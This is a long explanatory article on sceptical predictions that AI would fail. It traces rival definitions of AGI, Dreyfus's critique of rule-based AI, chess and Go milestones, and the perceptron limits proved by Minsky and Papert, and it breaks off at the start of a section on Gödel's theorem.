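# Why sceptics say AI will never work, and what happened to their predictions

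## What sceptics claim, from "impossible" to "not soon"

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or recognising a face. The name comes from the organisers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College in the United States. According to the book excerpt *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), they expected ten men to make "a significant advance" in two months on problems that included getting machines to use language and be creative. Critics have disputed such hopes ever since. Some have argued that no machine could ever think, others that the machines of their own day could not, and many have disputed only how soon the predicted advances would come.

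Most of the dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. Capability scepticism is doubt that AI systems can do a given kind of task, or ever will. Impact scepticism is doubt that AI systems, however capable, will change the economy or society much or soon. The two terms cover several distinct positions, and a result that refutes one may have no bearing on another.

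### From written rules to reasoning models

Until the 1980s most researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programs reason with rules and symbols that people have written. To translate French into English, a programmer would type in a dictionary and a grammar, and the program would apply them step by step. Anyone who can read the code can see why the program gave its answer. But the program fails wherever the programmer forgot a rule, and ordinary language has many idioms that are easy to miss.

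A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights rather than such a rulebook. A large network has billions of weights, which training adjusts using examples. To train a network to translate French into English, an algorithm compares the network's translation of a sentence with a human one, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After enough repetitions the network translates tolerably, though nobody wrote the final weights or can easily interpret them. The approach became dominant in the field after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network called AlexNet on two graphics cards and decisively beat older techniques in an image-recognition contest.

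A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on an enormous collection of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It learns some translation in the process, because the next line of a bilingual menu is hard to predict without some French. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is an LLM with additional training to write out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can draft two readings of an ambiguous sentence and compare them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Critics of "language models" in 2021 were therefore describing systems that answered without first writing out such steps.

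Scaling means improving a model by using more data, more parameters (also called weights) and more computing power. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, equations that predict how a language model's error falls as these inputs grow. The error falls steadily but slowly. *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's observation, based on that work, that halving the error takes about a million times more computing power. That corresponds to an error proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so halving it requires multiplying the computing power by 2 to the power 20, or about 1.05 million. Developers have kept paying for more, and the computing power behind leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2012. The equations don't predict whether a lower error at predicting text brings general intelligence.

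Researchers compare AI systems by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, but the scores can mislead. If test items or their answers have leaked into the training data, which is called contamination, a model may be repeating memorised answers. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of unfamiliar games under the standard harness and 99.9 per cent under one that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers then checked, notes that leading benchmarks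 often saturate within two years. Once a benchmark is saturated, the best systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them.

### Rival definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard points out that this requires both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each action. Sarma and colleagues list another definition that requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and a third, "transformative AI", that requires it to change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition based on psychology. They split human cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and measured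 AI systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with long-term memory among the largest gaps.

Popular standards for AGI vary even more. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The "coffee test" requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which no system without a body can attempt. Under one of the definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a strong AI would have to be conscious. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that even "human-level" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what time and tools are allowed.

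The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats generality and level of intelligence as independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general enough to be asked about anything, though barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, accordingly told Musser that AGI arrived with language models. Joscha Bach, a researcher who championed AGI early on, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less reading than current models need.

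These differences became public in September 2026. When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model that created AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026). The company's launch materials made no formal claim. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived but did not define it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, replied that such announcements confuse the debate and that Astra falls short of conventional definitions, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Commercial interest makes agreement less likely, since many definitions come from the companies themselves. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) complains that the companies fit these definitions to the features of their own models.

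The disagreement about AGI is not only about how to define it. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, using the same definition and the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) comes close to a purely verbal explanation for one episode, the dispute after a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023. In its account, the parties largely agreed about what the model did and disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

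### Five claims and what would refute them

"AI will never work" can stand for any of these:

- Impossibility: no computer can be generally intelligent.
- Method: current methods cannot produce general intelligence, though others might.
- Timing: general intelligence will not arrive soon.
- Mind: AI systems perform well but do not really think.
- Impact: AI systems are capable, or will be, but will change little.

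A single machine would refute the claim that AI is impossible, provided people had agreed beforehand what the machine must do. No number of failed attempts can prove the claim, because the next design might succeed. Its defenders therefore tend to argue from a principle, such as a theorem of mathematical logic about the limits of computation. Opponents can look for a gap in that proof even if they have no working machine.

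The method claim is more modest and harder to test. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a version of it. He argues that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how an environment works that a system can use to predict what actions will do. General intelligence from an LLM would prove him wrong. Short of that, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more to see whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks, causal inference and long multi-step problems. But methods change gradually. A reasoning model with a search engine and a code interpreter descends from the LLMs of 2020, and when it succeeds, enthusiasts can credit the LLM while critics credit the additions. The claim can be refuted only if critics say in advance which additions would count as a new method.

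"Not soon" can be proved right or wrong once someone attaches a date, but it also needs a definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two questions seem to describe much the same machine, and Sarma and colleagues list the 69-year gap as an effect of wording. A forecast of "decades away" therefore deserves little weight unless the forecaster defines what is being predicted.

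The mind claim is about how a system gets its results. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking in the way they do. A sceptic can grant that a machine has the first and deny that it has the second. The best-known argument for doing so is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language. Some versions of the claim can be tested. If a critic says that thinking requires a world model, and that a system without one will fail when a familiar problem changes slightly, researchers can change the problem or search the network for the model. But another critic may allow that a machine could behave exactly as a thinking person does in every circumstance, with any internal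 organisation, and still deny that it thinks because it is only a computer. He may be right, but he has made no prediction, so a machine's successes and failures are not evidence for or against his view.

The impact claim is tested by economic statistics rather than test scores. Growth in output per worker far above its usual rate would count against it, as would the rapid loss of whole occupations. The view that AI is a "normal technology" is a version of this claim. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it transforms society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

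Some of these claims imply others. If no computer can be generally intelligent, then current methods cannot produce general intelligence and it will not arrive soon. The reverse does not hold, because if current methods fail, companies can try different ones. If a machine built with current methods met an agreed definition of AGI next year, it would refute the claims about impossibility, method and timing, but not the claims that such a machine does not think or will change little.

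### "AI will never write a good novel"

This claim could mean several things, even once we settle what "good" means (winning a prize, for example, or being preferred by readers who don't know who wrote the work) and how much prompting and editing a person may contribute.

A sceptic who says AI will never write a good novel could mean three things. If she means it is impossible, a good novel by any computer, even in the year 2300, would prove her wrong. If she means that LLMs cannot do it, a good novel by a quite different kind of machine would not refute her. If "never" is an exaggeration for "not in the next ten years", neither would a good novel that appears in the eleventh year.

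She may instead mean that a computer's output, however good, would not be *written*, because nobody's experience went into it. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued this in a 1949 lecture, which the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Jefferson wanted a sonnet composed "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". On this reading, neither the manuscript nor the prize is evidence for or against her claim. Turing answered that the same standard, applied strictly, would stop anyone from knowing that another person thinks. He proposed questioning the machine about its sonnet, as an examiner questions a student, and doubted that Jefferson would maintain his objection if the answers stayed good.

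Or she may be thinking of literature as a business, and mean that machine-written novels won't sell because readers want a human author. Then only sales figures could show that she was wrong, however good the novels were.

### Turing's list and the moving goalposts

Turing had heard many claims of this type, which he called "arguments from various disabilities". The people who made them accepted that machines might do everything mentioned so far, but said that no machine would ever do X. Their examples of X included falling in love, telling right from wrong, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

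Turing noted that people seldom gave reasons for these statements, and he thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. Those machines were ugly, each served one narrow purpose, and each was useless for a slightly different one, so people concluded that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is therefore silly to learn French. He thought many of the limits people had noticed came from small storage capacity. His warning about generalizing from limited experience also applies to optimists who assume that a few years of rapid progress will continue indefinitely.

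Turing also suspected that many of the objections were the argument from consciousness in disguise. He wrote that people are unimpressed when told how a machine could do something, because the method must be mechanical and so seems "really rather base". This anticipates what is now called the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the pattern in *Machines Who Think*, and an old joke in the field defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Reading printed text, for example, was once a core problem of AI and is now a feature of office scanners.

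Deni Ellis Béchard's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) makes the charge in its title against critics of LLMs. His best example is the Turing test. Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. He predicted that in about fifty years the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of success after five minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed a test of this kind in 2025. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) quotes Béchard's remark that "the achievement barely made the news".

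A fair reply to Béchard is that people picked their tests before anyone knew how a machine might pass them. They had seen only people do X, so they assumed that anything that could do X must be intelligent. Then an engineer found a way to do X that was useful for nothing else. A program that plays superb chess but cannot play draughts shows that chess does not require the intelligence they assumed it did, so dropping chess as a test corrects a mistake.

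The essay *Summits and Goalposts* (2026) distinguishes corrections from excuses using a criterion from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When the orbit of Uranus departed from Newtonian predictions, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated its position, and found Neptune. Ptolemaic astronomers dealt with anomalies by adding epicycles, which fit the old data but predicted nothing new. By this standard, critics may abandon a test that machines have passed if they propose a better one and predict how machines will do on it. Critics who explain away each success and never name a result that would change their minds are making excuses.

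The criterion is a sound way to judge a critic's conduct, but it doesn't settle whether the machine is intelligent. It also doesn't excuse forgetting the original forecast. Suppose a critic said that no machine would do X without understanding, and decided after a machine did X that the task had never required understanding. The critic may well have learned something true about X, but the prediction was still false.

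## Hubert Dreyfus, chess and the failure of rule-based AI

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later at Berkeley, was among the first critics to read AI researchers' technical papers and compare their results with their promises. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of symbolic AI, made four such promises, each with a ten-year deadline, in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of an address Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. They predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", if it was allowed to compete. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount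 that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech.

Later promises were broader. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years". Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) cites a prediction by Marvin Minsky of MIT that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. It also quotes *Life* magazine of 20 November 1970, in which several computer scientists expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to fifteen years, and one with genius-level intelligence a few months later. *Life* attributed an estimate of three to eight years to Minsky, who later said the magazine had misquoted him.

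Simon and Newell had some grounds for confidence. By 1957 their Logic Theorist, written with the programmer J. C. Shaw, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It searched through possible steps using heuristics, rules of thumb that often shorten a search but sometimes fail. Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), found a difference between its current position and its goal, applied an operation that reduces that kind of difference, and repeated the cycle. Simon and Newell thought everyday planning worked the same way. For example, a father who wants to get his son to nursery school has to reduce the distance between his son and the school. A car can do that, but the car needs a battery, so he can telephone a repair shop that has batteries.

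### Four assumptions about minds and machines

RAND, a research organisation, hired Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI programme there. According to Brey (2001), the contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. In his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus described a recurring pattern of quick success on easy cases, bold predictions, and then stagnation. He compared this to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and were encouraged to spend centuries trying to make gold by similar means. He also compared it to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress toward the moon, though he could never reach it by climbing taller trees.

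In 1965 Dreyfus traced the field's optimism to a single belief, that all thinking proceeds in discrete steps. By 1972 he had divided this belief into four assumptions. One of them, the biological assumption, is that the brain processes information with something like on/off switches. Physiologists had already found that nerve cells combine incoming signals in graded, continuous ways before they fire. Dreyfus added that even a digital brain would not support Simon's case, since it might be a vast array of randomly connected cells with no heuristics.

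The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information, often unconsciously. Newell and Simon had tried to test this by asking people to think aloud while they solved logic problems, then comparing the transcripts with the steps GPS took. One comparison left five discrepancies. At one point the person went back and corrected an earlier step, which nothing in GPS corresponded to. Newell and Simon still concluded that they had a general framework for understanding how people solve problems. Dreyfus replied that a theory with unexplained exceptions is at best a working hypothesis.

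The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express all knowledge, including practical know-how. This is easier to defend, because it doesn't require that people follow those rules. Dreyfus gave the example of a chemical solution settling into equilibrium. A computer can solve the equations that describe the process, but the liquid isn't solving them. Similarly, a program might reproduce what a person does by following rules that aren't in the person's head.

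The ontological assumption is that the world consists of logically independent facts, so a programmer could give them to a computer one by one with their meanings complete. An engineer who only wants a working machine can give up the biological and psychological assumptions, but she still needs the epistemological and ontological ones if she intends to write the machine's knowledge down.

### Deciding which facts matter

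Dreyfus illustrated the difficulty with a bet on a horse race. A bettor usually considers the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance, and Dreyfus allowed that a machine restricted to these might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just fought with the owner, and occasionally such a fact decides the race. A program that examined every possibly relevant fact would never finish, but if it ignored everything outside a fixed list, it would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would catch. Sampling the ignored facts at random doesn't help, because the programmer would first have to list them, or at least their kinds, and outside a game like chess nobody can complete that list.

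If a programmer adds a rule for deciding what is relevant, the program needs another rule to recognise when the first one applies, and so on. Dreyfus took this regress from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He thought people escape it because they are already in a situation, with bodies, needs and purposes that make some things stand out. One of his examples was the sentence "The idea is in the pen", spoken in a conversation about promising authors. A listener finds it odd but understands it at once. A program with rules about which physical objects fit into fountain pens, playpens and pig pens would have to reject it or guess. If the programmer adds a rule for this figure of speech, another speaker can break that rule too.

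Dreyfus thought that skill also depended on noticing what matters before reasoning about it. In one of Newell and Simon's transcripts, a chess player first says that he notices an undefended rook, and then works through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers far fewer than a hundred positions per move, so he can't have found the rook by examining everything on the board. Dreyfus argued that cues from the whole board remain at the margin of the player's awareness and make one area look promising. If the player were instead searching unconsciously and very fast, it would be strange for him to switch to slow, conscious search just when he reached the interesting part.

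These arguments are strong against a program that must list its facts and rules in advance, but weaker against machines in general. Human bettors can also overlook a horse's allergy, and a machine can be useful without considering everything. The mathematician Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, made a more basic complaint in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which the website Daily Papert reproduces. He accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could do something because he couldn't imagine how one would. The accusation fairly describes how Dreyfus moved from saying that nobody knows how to write these rules to saying that no digital computer will do this.

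### What became of the rule-based programs

Machine translation gave Dreyfus his clearest early evidence. American government agencies spent about $20 million on it in the decade after the first mechanical dictionary of 1954. Dreyfus reports that a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1966 that there was no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Newell and a colleague retired GPS in 1967. Its data structures filled the computer's memory so quickly that it could solve only modest problems. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes him as increasingly occupied with the inflexibilities that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. It credits him and others with vast progress over the next thirty years.

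In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His 1973 report found that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies so fast as a problem grows that a method that works on a toy case becomes useless on a real one. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the nervous system, and objected mainly to the work on general-purpose robots that researchers hoped would connect the two. The government then cut support for AI at most British universities. His report was an outsider's reading of the literature, not an experiment, but he identified the same obstacle that Dreyfus had described in chess and theorem proving.

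A later project, Cyc, makes it harder to blame the failure of GPS on the small computers of the 1960s. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 as an attempt to write down common sense as explicit statements. Over the following decades its staff entered millions of them, on vastly better machines, but general intelligence did not follow. Rule-based programs did succeed commercially in narrow jobs where experts could say beforehand which facts mattered, such as checking that the parts of a computer order fit together. Dreyfus was right that symbolic AI would not scale up to ordinary human intelligence, and his explanation fits both its successes and its failures.

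He was also right to distrust the timelines. No computer was chess champion in 1967, and in 1985 none could do all the work a man can do. The theorem forecast had an awkward start when a reviewer announced that a geometry program had discovered a proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles, and that Pappus had given the proof around AD 300. But Dreyfus put no date on his own forecast that the boundary of what digital computers could do "may be near".

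### From Mac Hack to Deep Blue

The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Dreyfus reported this with some pleasure in 1965 and added that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and AI researchers were delighted. The writer Alvin Toffler treated the game as refuting a claim that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, replied that he had only described the programs of 1965.

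Dreyfus was right about the sentence in dispute, but the defence doesn't apply to everything he wrote about chess. Elsewhere in the same report he argued that any program which discards some moves to save time will sometimes discard the winning one, and that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". On the next page he called this "only a practical objection", since a computer could in principle calculate every possible game. A few pages later he suggested that refining a program's judgement of positions would eventually run into a limit of principle. In 1972, after Mac Hack had lost every tournament game for two years, he wrote that its progress seemed to have stopped and that this was just what one would expect from a digital computer.

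He also had trouble saying where the limit lay. His 1965 report divides intelligent activities into four areas. It puts draughts (checkers) and the simple game nim in an area where machines can succeed by calculation, and chess and Go in one where they can succeed only to a small extent. Papert called Dreyfus's explanation of this difference a muddle. In the 1972 version of this classification, noughts and crosses replaces draughts beside nim, and Dreyfus discusses the leading draughts program, which had by then beaten a former Connecticut champion, along with the harder games.

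Chess programs kept improving, and in May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue was a rule-based program. It examined about 200 million positions a second and evaluated them with criteria that its programmers had written and tuned with help from grandmasters.

Dreyfus had seen evidence that this might happen. The logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in under five minutes, without heuristics. Dreyfus himself remarked that programs without heuristics did at least as well as programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two. If programs kept failing to imitate human selectivity, a much faster machine might win by relying on it less. Dreyfus acknowledged that only experiment could show how far faster machines would go, but he guessed they would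 not go much further.

Deep Blue doesn't vindicate Simon's account of chess either. Simon thought masters played well because of selective heuristics, and he wanted programs that worked the same way. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts his own chess programs, which imitated selective human search, with more powerful programs such as Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, which made up for a lack of chess knowledge with massive computing power. A machine that needs hundreds of millions of positions where a person needs fewer than a hundred is evidence for Dreyfus's view that people don't play by counting out, but also evidence against his view that a machine would have to play as people do to beat them.

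### A philosopher's forecasts, assessed in 2014

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined Dreyfus's 1965 report as one of five case studies. It classed him as an intelligent outsider with no apparent expertise in AI, found his criticisms "astoundingly prescient", and judged that he was often right for the right reasons. He had foreseen that the optimism of 1965 would fade and understood why ambiguity, context and unconscious recognition would be hard for computers.

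Armstrong and colleagues thought Dreyfus's main error was to push his predictions to extremes. By 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, produce understandable translations of most passages, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues depend on wordplay. Dreyfus later maintained that he had never called AI achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues give that no weight, because the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit on progress. It does, but the limit applied to intelligence in digital computers programmed by the methods he knew. This was a method claim, in the previous section's terms, and he thought machines of an entirely different kind might eventually succeed.

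They seem generous in counting it in his favour that "decent chess computers" were still a long way off in 1965, since within two years one was good enough to beat him. Whether he deserves the credit depends on how well a computer must play to count as decent, and nobody had settled that beforehand.

Armstrong and colleagues' comparison with the 1956 Dartmouth conference is more instructive. Dreyfus, a philosopher, made more reliable forecasts than the conference's organisers, although they were leading experts with a careful plan and by any reasonable standard should have done better. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the computer scientists of 1965 should have been less certain, and should have watched to see whether the cycle of success and stagnation continued. They don't conclude that people should trust outsiders, who are usually wrong.

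Few AI researchers took Dreyfus seriously. At a RAND meeting the year after his report appeared, participants called it "sinister" and "hilariously funny", and Papert protested against "crediting Dreyfus with any good". Dreyfus had made a calm hearing less likely by comparing AI researchers to alchemists. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Armstrong and colleagues quote, thought that a less aggressive version might have led researchers to act on some of his comments much earlier.

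### AlphaGo and learned intuition

After Deep Blue, people who still thought that intuition was beyond computers could point to Go. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with roughly 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for judging who is ahead. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed ten years. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, expected to beat AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, by at least four games to one, but in March 2016 he lost to it by that score.

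AlphaGo combined search with neural networks. One network learned from millions of positions in strong players' games to predict which moves were worth considering, then improved by playing against versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. The search explored the moves that the first network favoured and used the second to help judge the resulting positions. In 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, became a stronger player than AlphaGo after starting with only the rules.

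This division of labour resembles Dreyfus's own account of the game. His 1965 table lists "global intuition and detailed counting out" as the appropriate procedure for chess and Go. AlphaGo's search does the counting out, and its networks do something like the zeroing in, since they narrow the choice of moves by responding to the whole board. Nobody wrote rules for this. AlphaGo therefore doesn't refute Dreyfus's argument that programmers could not write down an expert's intuition, because DeepMind had the program learn instead. But it does refute his claim that digital computers could not supply this kind of intuition well enough to play such games at a high level.

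Success at Go is much weaker evidence about horse races, because every fact that matters in Go is on the board and the rules specify exactly what counts as winning. Dreyfus had always distinguished such games from everyday situations, where there is no fixed limit on which facts may be relevant. For translating natural language and recognising varied, distorted patterns, his table lists the appropriate kind of computer program as "None". Neural networks on digital computers now do both, so the entry is wrong about digital computers, though it was right about the rule-based programs of the time.

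In 1972 Dreyfus noted that a computer could simulate a randomly connected network such as a perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples, and that this would not be a heuristic program in Simon's sense. He also said that his argument was against programming a fully formed adult intelligence. He left open whether a computer could start like a child and learn, though he doubted that it could avoid the same difficulties.

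By 1988 neural networks were back in fashion. In an essay that year, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described two schools of AI. One treated intelligence as problem solving and relied on logic, while the other treated it as learning and relied on statistics. The brothers were pleased to see the second school revive but did not expect it to succeed easily. A network might generalise from its examples in ways that no person would find sensible. To share human judgements of similarity, it might need a brain's size and structure, and perhaps a body and human needs as well. They thought networks might simply be getting their own deserved chance to fail. AlphaGo later generalised well enough to beat Lee Sedol without a body or needs, but the brothers had been thinking of a whole human life in a culture, which board games do not test.

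Dreyfus's most damaging mistake was about computing power. He accepted in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain, and that such a simulation need not follow humanlike rules. He dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and because solving even the simplest would take "a prohibitive amount of time". Engineers never learned the brain's equations, but they found that networks far cruder than the brain, trained on enough examples, could do much of what he thought required a new kind of machine. By the 2010s, ordinary digital chips were fast enough to train these networks.

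## Mathematical proofs offered against machine intelligence

Faster computers proved several of Dreyfus's forecasts wrong, because he had based them on what programs had done so far and on how people seem to think. More computing power would not overcome a theorem showing that some kind of machine cannot do a task, and critics have offered several such theorems since the 1960s. But a theorem applies only to a precisely defined mathematical object, so a critic who uses one against real machines also has to show that those machines, and the people they are supposed to match, fit the definition.

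### Perceptrons and the exclusive-or problem

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, the early neural network that Dreyfus mentioned. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. After each mistake, a learning rule shifts the weights slightly. If any set of weights sorts the training examples correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the MIT researchers who had clashed with Dreyfus, studied when such weights exist and published their results in *Perceptrons* (1969).

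The best-known example is exclusive-or. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The perceptron then has to meet four conditions:

- When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- When only the first input is 1, the output must be 1, so a > t.
- When only the second input is 1, the output must be 1, so b > t.
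- When both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. Therefore no weights can satisfy all the conditions, however long the machine trains.

Rosenblatt's perceptrons were more elaborate than this, with a layer of fixed detectors between the image and the adjustable weights. Each detector responded to a group of pixels. Such a machine can easily compute exclusive-or if one detector receives both inputs. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many pixels a single detector must receive. Their central example was deciding whether the number of black pixels is odd. This task, called parity, extends exclusive-or to any number of inputs. They proved that computing parity for an image of n pixels requires at least one detector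 that receives all n.

If no detector depends on more than k pixels, the perceptron's total, averaged over all images with m black pixels, is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. This average must be above the threshold when m is odd and no higher than the threshold when m is even, so it must cross that level n times as m goes from 0 to n, the number of pixels in the image. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k must be at least n. In an image of 20 by 20 pixels, some detector must therefore depend on all 400. That defeats the purpose of the design, which was to reach a verdict by weighing many small pieces of local evidence.

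These 1969 theorems still hold, but they cover only machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Adding a second layer is enough to solve exclusive-or. One hidden unit fires if at least one input is 1, another fires if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Minsky and Papert knew this, but nobody had a good way to train such a network. Rosenblatt's rule needs to know what a unit should have done in order to correct the weights that feed it, and the trainer knows that only for the output unit.

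Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone would find a useful method. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension [to many layers] is sterile", but they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment, and they allowed that somebody might discover a powerful learning theorem for such machines. Many later readers nevertheless treated this opinion as part of the proof.

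*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of claim. Some critics claim that a network cannot represent the required function with any weights. Others claim that suitable weights exist but that no feasible amount of data will lead a training method to them. Minsky and Papert proved a claim of the first kind about networks with one layer and guessed at a claim of the second kind about networks with several.

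Backpropagation proved the guess wrong. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on the output and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. If a smooth curve replaces the jump, calculus gives the effect of every weight on the final error, including weights in the early layers. The algorithm calculates these effects from the output backwards, so the trainer can correct the hidden units too. Paul Werbos had described the idea in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Rumelhart and his colleagues demonstrated it on problems that included exclusive-or and parity.

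Backpropagation lacked the guarantee that Rosenblatt's rule had. Training can stall at weights that no small change improves, even when much better ones exist. In the expanded edition of their book in 1988, Minsky and Papert still doubted that successes on small problems would carry over to large ones. Their doubt was reasonable at the time, and it was not resolved until AlexNet and the networks that followed it succeeded on large problems.

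Parity remains hard for neural networks to learn. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah, showed that when a network has to discover which of its many inputs count towards the parity, the direction of steepest improvement carries almost no information about which ones do. Multilayer networks can therefore represent functions that they have no practical way to learn from examples. They still learn to recognise faces and translate French. Unlearnable functions are therefore little reason to think a particular task is beyond these networks, unless someone shows that the task is one of those functions.

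### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic if it includes basic arithmetic and a machine could check its proofs. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any such system S, Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove G". If S is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

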